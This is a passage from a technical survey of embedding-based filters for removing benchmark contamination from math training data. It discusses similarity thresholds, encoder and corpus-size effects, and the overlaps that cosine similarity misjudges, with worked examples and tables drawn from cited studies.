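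*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) filtered its fine-tuning data by similarity rank, without a judge. Its models solve competition problems with the help of a program that runs code. After removing duplicates and word-level matches, the team ranked the remaining items with gte-large and deleted the five nearest to each test problem, whatever their similarity. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 30 problems each, so this step removed at most 450 items from a pool of several hundred thousand.

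With a fixed rank instead of a threshold, the developer doesn't need to know what a similarity of 0.9 means for a particular encoder, and the number of deletions has a known upper limit. The filter also removes every test problem's closest neighbours, including any paraphrase that a threshold would have narrowly missed.

The rule's weakness is that it removes the same number of neighbours however close they are. In the example above, removing the top two would delete c along with b, even though c has a similarity of only 0.48. If a test problem has 20 near-copies in the training data, removing the top five leaves 15. Luo and colleagues reduced that risk by removing duplicates first, but reworded copies can survive that step.

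Real duplicates can also rank well below the most similar match. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched training data for duplicates of competitive programming problems from CodeForces, the nearest item was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, but the 100 nearest included at least one for 75.9%. A cut-off at rank one or five would have left many of these duplicates in place. Duplicates of math problems may rank higher because the problems are usually shorter, but these results come only from programming.

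Searching from the training side avoids part of this difficulty. *MegaScience* (2025), which describes a collection of training data for science questions, matched each training question with the five nearest test questions from 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. A language model then judged the pairs. Because the limit of five applies to each training question, the model can examine all 20 copies of a test problem that appears 20 times in the training data.

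A fixed rank makes sense only for filtering training data. Every test problem has a nearest neighbour, so deleting every test problem that has one would delete the whole test. An evaluator could instead drop, say, the 10% of test problems with the highest s(t), but that would also remove 10% of a clean test.

### Average maximum similarity

A developer can also use the similarities to check a training set without removing anything. Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *MathAgent*, generated 1,000 math problems with a system of cooperating language models and wanted to show that the resulting gains did not come from leaked test problems. They calculated the average maximum similarity, which is the mean of s(t) over all M test problems:

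AMS = (s(t₁) + s(t₂) + ⋯ + s(t_M)) / M

They did this with all-mpnet-base-v2 for their own data and for two existing training sets, LIMO and s1K. Their data had the lowest average for most of the math tests, and they concluded that generating it had not leaked any additional information.

The average similarity is weak evidence about individual problems, because a few copies barely change it. Suppose that 495 of 500 test problems have a maximum similarity of 0.60, and the other five have exact copies in the training data. The average is 0.604, compared with 0.600 without the copies. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) has a real example from ARC, a set of school science questions. The average similarity between the ordinary training and test questions was 0.581 for the easier part and 0.534 for the harder part, yet the training data contained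 near-duplicates with a similarity close to 1. The researchers therefore also looked at the highest individual similarities.

The average also depends on the size of the training set. Adding training items can raise s(t) but never lower it, so a larger set tends to have a higher average even if it contains no leaks. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured how varied large math datasets were. Math problems are so similar to one another that maximum similarities approach 1 in large collections, so they switched to average similarity. Their leak check is less affected because its three training sets were similar in size, with about 800 to 1,000 problems each.

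### A published test-side filter

Published test-side filters for math benchmarks mostly use word matching. For *Concise-9B* (2026), a model trained to reason more briefly, the developers removed duplicates and problems that shared a 13-gram with the training data. This left 21 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, 19 from 2025 and 23 from 2026. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate math problems, did use a cosine-similarity threshold, but to delete test problems that were too similar to one another, not to training data. A threshold of 0.86 reduced its algebra problems from 4,663 to 583.

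The best-documented test-side filter based on cosine similarity to training data comes from general question answering. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* They trained one version of a small language model on a collection of question-answering datasets, and a second on the same collection plus two datasets meant to teach simple numerical reasoning. To find out whether any improvement came from memorized answers, they needed test questions with no close match in either version's training data.

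They took seven tests and first removed duplicates, of which one test, DROP, had more than 800. Then they encoded each question, including any passage that came with it, and each answer separately with an encoder called stsb-roberta-large. For a test item t and a training item x, they averaged the two similarities and multiplied by 100:

score(t, x) = 100 × [cos(question of t, question of x) + cos(answer of t, answer of x)] / 2

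They included the answers because a memorized answer inflates a test score only if it is also right for the test question. They kept a test item if its highest similarity score against any training item was below 60, a threshold they chose by reading the most similar pairs. A second, stricter subset also excluded items whose answer shared a word with the answer of the most similar training item.

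| Test | Type of question | Before filtering | Highest score below 60 | No shared answer word either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Numerical reasoning about a passage | 3,277 | 867 | 652 |
| DROP-CS | Slightly altered DROP items | 478 | 154 | 110 |
| ROPES | Reasoning about a described situation | 1,688 | 307 | 197 |
| NewsQA | News articles | 4,341 | 1,204 | 759 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1,838 | 1,354 | 588 |
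| CSQA | Common sense | 1,221 | 233 | 129 |
| QASC | School science | 926 | 139 | 99 |

The threshold removed most of every test except PIQA, leaving 26% of DROP's items and 15% of QASC's. The filter also found matches that a search for long runs of shared words would probably miss. For example, it gave a score of 95.14 to a pair of questions whose answer is a barometer. The test question was "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?", and the training question asked which weather instrument measures air pressure.

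This scoring rule would not transfer well to math. Hartill and colleagues noticed that it was much more likely to remove items with numeric answers, because so many of those answers are small numbers such as 1, 2 or 5. To avoid that bias, they removed all items with numeric answers from DROP and DROP-CS before filtering. Identical answers have a cosine of 1, so the questions need a similarity of only 0.2 to bring the score to 60. AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, so a large training set will contain many problems with the same answer as any given test problem. Most of those pairs would probably pass 0.2 just because both texts are math problems, so the filter could delete nearly the whole test. A test-side filter for math would do better to compare only the questions, or to give the final answer much less weight.

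## How is the threshold chosen?

Published thresholds range from 0.5 to 0.96, and a value that works in one project may be useless in another. The table below lists thresholds from filters in earlier sections and one from cybersecurity. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) describes a cybersecurity chat model from Cisco and a search for benchmark questions in public post-training datasets. HumanEval, which appears in two rows, is a set of 164 short Python tasks.

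| Source | Encoder | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | Two small sentence encoders | 0.5 | Detecting reworded MMLU questions |
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | multi-qa-MiniLM, one of those two | 0.6 | Detecting reworded HumanEval tasks |
| Yang, Chiang and colleagues | CodeLlama | 0.9 | Detecting reworded HumanEval tasks |
| Hartill and colleagues | stsb-roberta-large | 0.6, averaged over question and answer | Removing test questions |
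| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.75 | Choosing training items for an LLM judge to check |
| Weerawardhena and colleagues | A Sentence Transformers model | 0.8 | Measuring overlap between training sets and benchmarks |
| *UGMathBench* | text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.86 to 0.96, by subject | Removing duplicates within a benchmark |
| Singh and colleagues | E5-Large | 0.90 | Removing solved problems from a retrieval collection |
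| *ResearchMath-14K* | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.9 | Removing duplicates within a training collection |

A developer who copies a number from this table also needs the same encoder, similar texts and a training set of similar size.

### Differences between encoders

Encoder training mostly determines which texts are closer together than others, not how high their similarity should be. In contrastive training, the most common method, each text has a matching partner, and training adjusts the encoder until the text is closer to its partner than to unrelated texts. With some settings a small gap is enough, so one encoder may give the partner a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated texts 0.8, while another may give them 0.7 and 0.1. Both encoders rank the texts correctly, but they need different thresholds.

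A simplified model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that all of an encoder's vectors have a common part, which makes up a share c of their squared length. If r is the cosine similarity of the parts that differ, then the similarity of two whole vectors is

cos = c + (1 − c) × r

If r is 0 for two unrelated problems and 0.8 for a problem and its paraphrase, then with c = 0.2 the unrelated pair has a similarity of 0.20 and the paraphrase pair 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. With c = 0.8, the similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, and the same threshold flags every pair. Real vectors don't divide this neatly, but many encoders give unrelated texts a similarity well above zero.

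On the same HumanEval tasks, Yang, Chiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for CodeLlama and 0.6 for a small sentence encoder. CodeLlama probably needed a higher threshold because Meta trained it to predict the next token of programs, not to give similar texts similar embeddings.

The useful range of thresholds can be narrow. Singh and colleagues used E5-Large to filter a retrieval collection, removing everything with a similarity above 0.90. The similarity between a MATH-500 problem and its nearest remaining neighbour still averaged 0.866, with a 90th percentile of 0.884 and a 99th percentile of 0.896. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.884 would therefore have flagged neighbours of about 50 more of the 500 problems. With one of the small sentence encoders in the table, a change of 0.016 would probably matter much less.

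Singh and colleagues attribute the high average to the many structurally similar problems in synthetic math collections, not to leaked answers. The average was 0.864 for the questions alone, so including the solutions in the embedding made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered slightly more. For GSM8K, the average was 0.843 and the 90th percentile was 0.868, so a threshold of 0.884 would have flagged less than a tenth of the problems.

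### Differences between subjects

Texts on one subject share vocabulary and notation, which raises their similarity just as a common part in the vectors does. Yang, Chiang and colleagues plotted the similarities among questions within several MMLU subjects and could not find one threshold that suited them all, because the distributions differed so much. A threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would make reworded sociology questions hard to detect, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated pairs in abstract algebra.

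The same problem arises within math. *UGMathBench* compared problems within each of 16 subjects to remove duplicates from 14,444 undergraduate problems collected from a university's online homework system. It chose each subject's threshold by reading pairs of problems. The table shows seven of the subjects.

| Subject | Threshold | Problems before | Problems after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
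| Algebra | 0.86 | 4,663 | 583 | 87% |
| Combinatorics | 0.89 | 140 | 88 | 37% |
| Single-variable calculus | 0.90 | 3,234 | 982 | 70% |
| Linear algebra | 0.93 | 1,235 | 498 | 60% |
| Abstract algebra | 0.94 | 58 | 42 | 28% |
| Complex analysis | 0.95 | 129 | 51 | 60% |
| Set theory and logic | 0.96 | 94 | 69 | 27% |

Some of this variation may come from the people who read the pairs. A homework system can contain dozens of almost identical algebra exercises, and with 4,663 to choose from, the developers could delete generously. These are not decontamination thresholds, but they suggest that a single threshold for MATH-500, which mixes seven subjects, will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A developer could set one for each subject, but would then need to check enough pairs in every subject.

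Weerawardhena and colleagues had a similar problem in cybersecurity, where texts had high similarities by default. They suggest this is because the texts share specialized terms and encoders see too little security writing in training to learn finer distinctions. They raised their threshold to 0.8 after finding that this removed false positives, such as general discussions of security, while keeping real overlaps. They also ignored pairs above 0.95 because their exact-match search had already covered near-identical texts. A filter without such a search should have no upper limit.

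Advanced math probably has the same two problems. Research questions in one field share much of their terminology, and most encoders were trained on much less of it than of everyday English.

### The effect of corpus size

Even with the same encoder and subject, a larger training set produces more false positives, because each test problem has more chances to resemble something by accident. Let f be the probability that the filter flags an unrelated pair, and N the number of training items. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that the filter wrongly flags a given test problem is

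P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The expected number of wrongly flagged problems in a test of 500 is then 500 × P:

| Training items (N) | f = 0.0000001 | f = 0.000001 | f = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 48 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 316 | 500 |

With 100,000 training items, a threshold with a false-positive rate of one in a million pairs wrongly flags about 48 problems, and one with a rate of one in 100,000 wrongly flags 316. To keep the number at five, the developer needs a threshold with a rate of about one in 10 million. If the training set grows tenfold, the rate has to fall tenfold, which requires a higher threshold.

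The independence assumption is unrealistic, since training sets contain groups of similar problems that tend to match a test problem together or not at all. If the 100,000 items consisted of 10,000 groups of ten near-copies, there would be only about 10,000 independent comparisons, and an f of 0.00001 would wrongly flag 48 test problems instead of 316. Test problems also differ in how many close neighbours they have, with a routine question about percentages having many more than an unusual geometry problem. For a given average f, both effects concentrate the false matches on fewer test problems, so the formula overestimates how many are wrongly flagged.

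A threshold that removes little training data can remove most of a test set. Suppose a developer compares 500 test problems with 100,000 training items, and the filter wrongly flags a fraction f = 0.00001 of the 50 million pairs, or about 500 pairs. Removing the flagged test problems would lose 316 of the 500, or 63%. Removing the flagged training items instead would lose about 499, or 0.5%.

Weerawardhena and colleagues, for example, searched public collections of instructions and answers for matches to GSM8K and MATH, then had an LLM judge check matches. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's problems that had a match by cosine similarity and the percentage that the judge confirmed.

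| Training dataset | Items | GSM8K: flagged | GSM8K: confirmed | MATH: flagged | MATH: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | 63.5 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 91.0 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 11.6 | 0.1 | 32.4 | 0.7 |
| WizardLM Evol Instruct | 70,000 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 0.3 |
| Tülu 2 | 326,154 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 939,343 | 83.0 | 4.4 | 52.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenOrca | 4,233,923 | 90.6 | 0.8 | 26.2 | 0.3 |

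Except for Open-Platypus on MATH, most flagged problems had no confirmed overlap. Open-Platypus's creators disclosed that it includes MATH problems, and there the filter and the judge largely agreed. With OpenOrca, the filter flagged nine in ten GSM8K problems, but the judge confirmed fewer than one in a hundred of those. The confirmed percentages may be somewhat low because the judge checked a subset of the matches, according to Weerawardhena and colleagues.

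For GSM8K, the flagged percentage rises with the size of the dataset, except for Open-Platypus. MATH shows no such pattern, and Tülu 2 has fewer matches than Alpaca although it is six times as large. If all the GSM8K matches are false, the formula above gives an f of about 0.6 per million pairs for OpenOrca and 40 per million for Open-Platypus, with the same encoder and threshold. Much of OpenOrca has nothing to do with arithmetic, so a typical item in it is less likely to resemble a GSM8K problem. A developer can't predict the number of false positives from the size of the training set alone, and has to measure it.

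### Plotting the maximum similarities

A developer can start by plotting the maximum similarity s(t) of every test problem. If the only contamination is a few copies, the plot may show a broad hump of ordinary neighbours and a small cluster near 1. Any threshold in the gap between them then gives the same result. Paraphrases and close variants tend to fill the gap, and then the plot alone can't show where real overlap begins.

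Plotting the maximum similarities for a second group of problems that can't be in the training data, such as those from an exam held after the developer collected it, shows how similar the nearest training problem can be without contamination, given this encoder and training set. If 5% of the new problems have a neighbour at 0.88 or above, a threshold of 0.88 would wrongly flag roughly 5% of a clean test. This estimate already includes the effect of corpus size and doesn't assume independence. However, it holds only if the new problems match the old ones in subject and style, and a single year's AIME has only 30 problems, too few to measure a 5% rate precisely.

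### Labelling pairs in bands

The developer next reads pairs of problems and decides which ones overlap. To do this, the developer must first define overlap, and in particular decide whether it includes variants of a problem with changed numbers. Two people who disagree about that will choose different thresholds from the same data.

It is better to divide the similarities into bands and label some pairs from each than to label random pairs, since almost all random pairs are obviously unrelated. In an example with invented numbers, a test has 500 problems, each paired with its nearest training item. The developer labels every pair in the top two bands and 50 from each of the others.

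| Maximum similarity | Test problems | Pairs labelled | Real overlaps found | Estimated overlaps in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 140 | 50 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates add up to 57 overlaps. From them the developer can calculate precision, the share of flagged problems that really overlap, and recall, the share of real overlaps that the filter flags:

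| Threshold | Flagged | Real overlaps flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 38 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 53 | 147 | 4 | 27% | 93% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 57 | 343 | 0 | 14% | 100% |

Recall is less certain than precision because it depends on rare overlaps in large bands. If one of 50 labelled pairs is an overlap, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. The band from 0.80 to 0.85 could therefore contain 20 overlaps instead of the estimated four, and recall at 0.85 could be closer to 70% than 93%. Labelling more pairs in that band would narrow the range. The estimates also omit any test problem whose duplicate is not its nearest neighbour, unless the developer labels the next few neighbours too.

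Choosing a threshold requires labeled pairs from both above and below it. *ResearchMath-14K* settled on 0.9 after its developers read borderline pairs at several thresholds. This reduced the collection from 20,835 problems to 14,056. They published three pairs with similarities between 0.898 and 0.900 that GPT-5.5 judged to be different problems, so a slightly lower threshold would have deleted distinct problems. Whether 0.9 is itself too low depends on how many pairs above it are also distinct, which these examples don't show. Singh and colleagues published examples from both sides of a threshold, but only two from each.

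### Planting known overlaps

Labelling only finds overlaps that are in the training data. If that data contains no translated test problems, developers can't tell from the labels whether the filter would catch one. They can test the filter on missing kinds of overlap by making altered copies of test problems and checking how many it flags.

The best-documented example of tuning a contamination filter uses string matching, not embeddings. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that builds public datasets for training reasoning models and removes test questions from them before training. To tune the filter, the researchers assembled 3,092 contaminated questions from MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, one in science and one in programming. Some were exact copies. In others, they placed the question inside a longer request, replaced words, variable names and numerical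 expressions with equivalents, or changed the sentence order, punctuation and paragraph breaks. They also wrote 3,000 new questions by hand as clean examples.

The final filter discards a training question if it shares a run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if a measure of character overlap reaches 75%. It missed 12 of the 3,092 contaminated questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. Looser settings wrongly discarded many more clean ones.

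With an embedding filter, the developer can do most of the work of choosing a threshold without the training data. Suppose a language model writes one paraphrase of each of 500 test problems, and the developer uses the encoder to measure how similar each paraphrase is to its original. If 475 of the 500 similarities are at least 0.91, a threshold of 0.91 will catch about 95% of paraphrases like these. The same calculation may give quite different thresholds for translations, or for variants with changed numbers if those count as overlap. The developer can also place copies of test problems inside longer documents to check whether the filter splits text properly.

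The result applies only to the kinds of change the developer planted. Guha and colleagues changed individual words and formatting, so their high recall doesn't mean the filter would catch a complete rewrite or a translation. *ResearchMath-14K* reports an even easier test, in which a word-matching search for benchmark overlap recovered all 71 exact copies that its developers had planted. This confirms only that the search worked, since any working search for shared runs of words would find exact copies.

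The clean examples need as much care as the planted ones. To test detection methods, Yang, Chiang and colleagues used 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Testing a filter on a small sample of random pairs is a reasonable way to compare methods, but not to set a threshold for a large training set. A filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unrelated pairs has a 90% chance of making no mistakes on 100 random pairs. If it compared each test problem with 100,000 training items, it would flag practically every problem. The clean examples should therefore include the hardest cases, which are the nearest neighbours that a person has judged unrelated.

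Precision also depends on how common contamination is. In the Guha test, about half the questions were contaminated, and so were roughly 99% of the questions the filter discarded. If a training set had a million questions, 1,000 of them contaminated, a filter with the same error rates would discard 996 contaminated questions and about 14,000 clean ones, for a precision of 7%. The filter would still be worth using, because the developer would lose only 1.4% of the clean data.

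### Weighing the errors

No threshold in the invented example avoids both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind is. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 catches 20 more real overlaps but wrongly flags 20 more problems, which is worthwhile if missing an overlap is worse than wrongly flagging a problem. Lowering it again to 0.85 catches another 14 overlaps but wrongly flags 126 more problems, which is worthwhile only if missing an overlap is more than nine times as bad as wrongly flagging a problem.

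A low threshold often makes sense for filtering training data, because a false positive removes only one problem out of perhaps hundreds of thousands, while a missed overlap may inflate the benchmark score. For filtering the test set, a threshold of 0.85 would discard 200 of the 500 problems, including 147 uncontaminated ones. Most evaluators would probably prefer 0.90 or higher and accept that some overlaps remain.

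A filter that passes its matches to an LLM judge can use a lower threshold than either, because a false positive adds only one call to the judge, while the judge never sees an overlap below the threshold. That explains the relatively low threshold of 0.75 in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, where a match alone doesn't remove anything. At 0.80 in the example above, the judge would have to read only 400 pairs, which takes little compute. For a training set with millions of matches, the compute needed to run the judge may determine the threshold.

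Developers can sometimes measure how much a missed overlap affects benchmark results. Singh and colleagues worried that the neighbours remaining below the 0.90 threshold might still reveal answers, since their system shows solved problems to a model during the test. For each of a selection of hard MATH-500 problems, they blocked every solved problem with the same final answer, between 200 and about 6,000 items per test problem. Accuracy did not fall, so the system's gains on those problems did not come from copied answers. The experiment used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, which received the solved problems only in its prompt. A model that trains on the same neighbours might benefit in other ways.

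### Reporting more than one threshold

A developer who compares scores at several thresholds can easily pick the one that gives the best result. Choosing the threshold before scoring any model prevents this, and publishing counts at other thresholds lets readers see how much the counts depend on the threshold.

*LARK* reports matches at several thresholds in an audit of math training problems, although it compares runs of characters instead of embeddings. On a 0-to-1 scale, 31 MATH-500 problems had a match at 0.4 or above, but only one had a match at 0.85 or above. No AIME 2024 problem had a match at any of the thresholds. The developers read all 31 matches and found none where the training problem's answer was correct for the test problem. A reader who thinks 0.85 is too lenient can see that a threshold as low as 0.4 would flag only 30 more problems, and what those problems look like.

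Even a few summary figures are useful. In *MathShikkha*, which also compares characters, the filter was set to remove candidate test problems with a similarity of 0.85 or more to a training problem, and it found none. The average similarity was 0.53, but the highest was 0.84, so a slightly lower threshold would have flagged at least one problem. For an embedding filter, the report should also state the encoder and its version, whether the vectors included solutions, and the number of training items, because changing any of these would change the results at the same threshold.

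## Which math problems does cosine similarity misjudge?

Cosine similarity depends more on the subject, wording and layout of two problems than on the numbers, signs and final question that determine their answers. An embedding filter therefore flags some problems that only look alike, and misses some that have the same solution but look different.

### Problems that look alike

Singh and colleagues filtered their collection of solved problems at a similarity threshold of 0.90, leaving the test sets whole, and published pairs from both sides of the threshold. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.956, both problems describe a square and a regular heptagon that share the side AD. The wording is the same except that the MATH-500 problem asks for angle BAC and the removed problem asks for "exterior angle" BAC.

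Whether the removal was an error depends on the diagram. Each interior angle of a regular heptagon is 900/7 degrees, or about 128.6. The test problem's answer is 270/7, or about 38.6 degrees, which is that angle minus the square's 90 degrees, so the square must lie inside the heptagon. If "exterior" means that the other problem's square lies outside, its answer is 360 − 90 − 900/7 = 990/7, or about 141.4 degrees. A model that had memorized that answer would get the test problem wrong. But Singh and colleagues describe the two figures as identical, in which case both problems may be about the same angle.

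Even if the answers differ, the solutions use the same two angles and differ by one subtraction step. The pair still overlaps under the broad definition of Spiesberger and colleagues, who count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Under a stricter definition, the match is a false positive. Singh and colleagues had good reason to remove the matching item either way, because their system shows solved problems to a model during the test, and they lost only one of about 600,000 items. A test-side filter with the same threshold would have deleted the MATH-500 problem, perhaps unnecessarily.

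In another removed pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.953, the task in both problems is to find the smallest c that fits a graph. The test problem's curve is y = a sin(bx + c) + d, and the other curve is y = a cos(bx + c). The method for reading c off the graph is the same, but since cos θ = sin(θ + π/2), even the same curve would need a different c in each formula.

The two published pairs that the filter kept both have a similarity of 0.898, although they are related in different ways:

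- One test problem writes sin⁷x as a combination of sin 7x, sin 5x, sin 3x and sin x, and asks for the coefficient of sin x, which is 35/64. Its neighbour does the same for sin³θ, where the coefficient is 3/4. The method is the same.
- The other test problem asks for the area of a small triangle inside a triangle with three medians. Its neighbour gives two perpendicular medians and asks for the area of the whole triangle. These problems share a topic and a few facts about medians, but the figures and the steps are different.

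No threshold could separate the shared method from the shared topic here, because the encoder gave both pairs the same score.

Matching characters leads to similar mistakes. In *LARK*'s audit of training problems, the highest score, 0.869, went to two questions about roots of unity, which are complex numbers z with zⁿ = 1 for some n. Each question asks for the smallest n for which every root of an equation satisfies zⁿ = 1. The test equation is z⁴ + z² + 1 = 0, and the training equation is z⁴ − z² + 1 = 0. Multiplying the test polynomial by z² − 1 gives z⁶ − 1, so every root satisfies z⁶ = 1, and the answer is 6. Multiplying the training polynomial by z² + 1 gives z⁶ + 1, so every root satisfies z⁶ = −1. The first power of these roots that equals 1 is the twelfth, so the answer is 12. An embedding filter would very likely flag this pair as well, since the texts differ by a single sign.

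A long shared set-up can also make problems with different questions score as similar. Another pair from the audit, with a score of 0.693, describes a hot-air balloon held by four ropes. The training problem asks for the length OH, while the test problem asks how much rope someone could save by replacing two of the ropes with one. The developers found no way to derive either answer from the other.

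### When a different problem outscores a reworded copy

Research on mathematical retrieval shows that real duplicates often score no higher than look-alikes, so a higher threshold can't remove all these false positives without also missing real duplicates. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 30,000 olympiad problems and tests whether encoders can find equivalent ones. It gives the example of x² + y² = 1, which describes the same circle as √(a² + b²) = 1. Retrieval models often place it closer to x + y = 1, a straight line whose equation has nearly the same symbols.

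In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) used this material to test two current encoders. For each of 500 problems, each encoder had to find a rewritten version among 117,088 items. The items also included near-misses, which keep the wording of a problem but change the mathematics.

One of the 500 problems asks for which positive whole numbers n the inequality √(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + ⋯ + √(x − n) < x holds for every x ≥ n. These were the closest items:

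| Item in the collection | Same problem? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality sign reversed | No | 0.860 |
| Sum replaced with a product | No | 0.840 |
| Moderately disguised rewrite | Yes | 0.831 |
| Lightly disguised rewrite, with m for n and the sum in Σ notation | Yes | 0.821 |
| Square roots replaced with cube roots | No | 0.816 |
| Unrelated problems | No | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The original has solutions n = 1 and n = 2, while the reversed version has none, because x eventually outgrows any fixed number of square roots. A threshold of 0.85 would flag only the reversed version, which is a different problem. Catching both rewrites would require a threshold of about 0.82, which would also flag two different problems.

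The top score is surprisingly low for two texts that differ by one character, possibly because retrieval encoders often process search queries and stored texts with different instructions. A contamination filter doesn't need that distinction and should encode both texts the same way.

Google's gemini-embedding-001 ranked the lightly disguised version first for 12.2% of the 500 problems, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for 8.6%. Both placed it in the top ten for at least 95% of problems. Neither ever ranked a heavily disguised version first. Gemini placed that version in the top ten for only 55.4% of problems, and Qwen3 for only 21.0%. When a wrong item came first, it nearly always shared more wording with the original than the correct item did.

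These failure rates are much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary data, because the collection contains deliberate near-misses for every problem. But training sets built by varying existing problems may resemble it more closely. Checking only the nearest neighbour of each test problem can also miss duplicates. A person or LLM judge shown only the reversed inequality will correctly reject it but never see the real duplicate, which ranks three places lower.

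Rashid and Kellis also ran Qwen3-Embedding-8B with the same weights on two different servers. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings of a given text averaged 0.9947 and never exceeded 0.999. This difference changed which heavily disguised problems reached the top ten. When many pairs lie just below a threshold, as in the collection that Singh and colleagues filtered, changing servers could push some of them over it.

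### Why encoders overlook numbers and signs

Encoders are trained mostly to separate texts about different things, so they seldom have to distinguish two texts that differ only in a number. This training is enough for a search engine, because someone looking for remainder problems is happy to find one with 8 in place of 9.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) measured how well embeddings represent numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one answer to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" gave an investor a 20% stake, and the other gave the same investor 5%. An encoder passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

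Encoders built from large language models were 56% accurate, compared with 51% for older designs. Accuracy also depended on the format of the numbers, and was 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers. Deng and colleagues think this is partly because encoders split long numbers into several tokens, which obscures their size. Writing the numbers out in words helped most encoders only slightly, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

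Another of their experiments is closer to what a contamination filter does. They took one sentence about a shareholder, filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the size of the holding, and compared each version with the next using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The similarities were close to 1, and higher than for the same numbers without the sentence. The shared text determined most of the embedding, so changing the number had little effect. A high score is reasonable for holdings of 500 and 501, which are similar, but in a math problem such a small change can produce a completely different answer.

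For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each coordinate, so a small detail is easily lost. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, convert embeddings to new axes that are easier to interpret. Each product in the sum then represents the meaning that two texts share along one axis. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the axes for a problem's topic make up 80% of its vector's squared length, those for its wording 17%, and those for its numbers and signs 3%. Compare it with two other problems:

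- A different problem has the same topic and wording, but its numbers and signs have nothing in common with the original's. The similarity is 0.80 + 0.17 = 0.97.
- A paraphrase has the same topic, numbers and signs, but completely different wording. The similarity is 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83.

A threshold of 0.90 flags the different problem and misses the paraphrase.

More generally, cosine similarity can give arbitrary results when training fixes only the inner products, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows. For example, a film recommender might be trained only to predict ratings from the inner product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector. Tripling the first coordinate of every film and dividing the first coordinate of every viewer by three leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it moves two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which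 raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8.

Developers usually train text encoders on cosine similarity itself, which removes much of this freedom, so the objection applies more to vectors from models trained for another purpose, such as the code model CodeLlama. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links the reliability of cosine similarity to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to crowd into a few directions, and offers a simple check for whether a given encoder is suitable for cosine similarity.

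### Overlaps that score too low

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes how NVIDIA searched its post-training data and found several kinds of overlap that a filter can easily miss. NVIDIA removed the overlap from the training data.

**Translations.** Several MATH-500 problems appeared in the training data in Chinese. They shared almost no runs of words with the English originals, so the embedding comparison must have sent them to the LLM judge, as it did all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75. The encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was trained on many languages. An English-only encoder such as E5-Large, which Singh and colleagues used, would have had little to compare besides digits and formulas. It might also have placed all Chinese problems close together because of their shared language.

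A multilingual encoder still misses translated problems if the threshold is too high. In NVIDIA's tests with altered benchmark questions, the judge caught nearly all of the translations that were found. The search also found prompts that differed in both language and numbers, including a version of a well-known puzzle about a short trip that gave the distance as 50 metres instead of 500.

Some of the Chinese versions also changed the final question to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. This change would turn the answer to the square and heptagon problem from 270/7 into 277. A model that learns to solve the new version still learns every step of the original solution.

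If the problem stays in the same language, the extra sentence probably lowers the similarity only a little. Checks that compare answers are the greater danger. The leak test by Singh and colleagues blocked solved problems that had the same final answer as the test problem, so it would have let through a version whose answer is 277. A filter that averages question and answer similarities, like the one Hartill and colleagues used, would also give such a pair a lower score.

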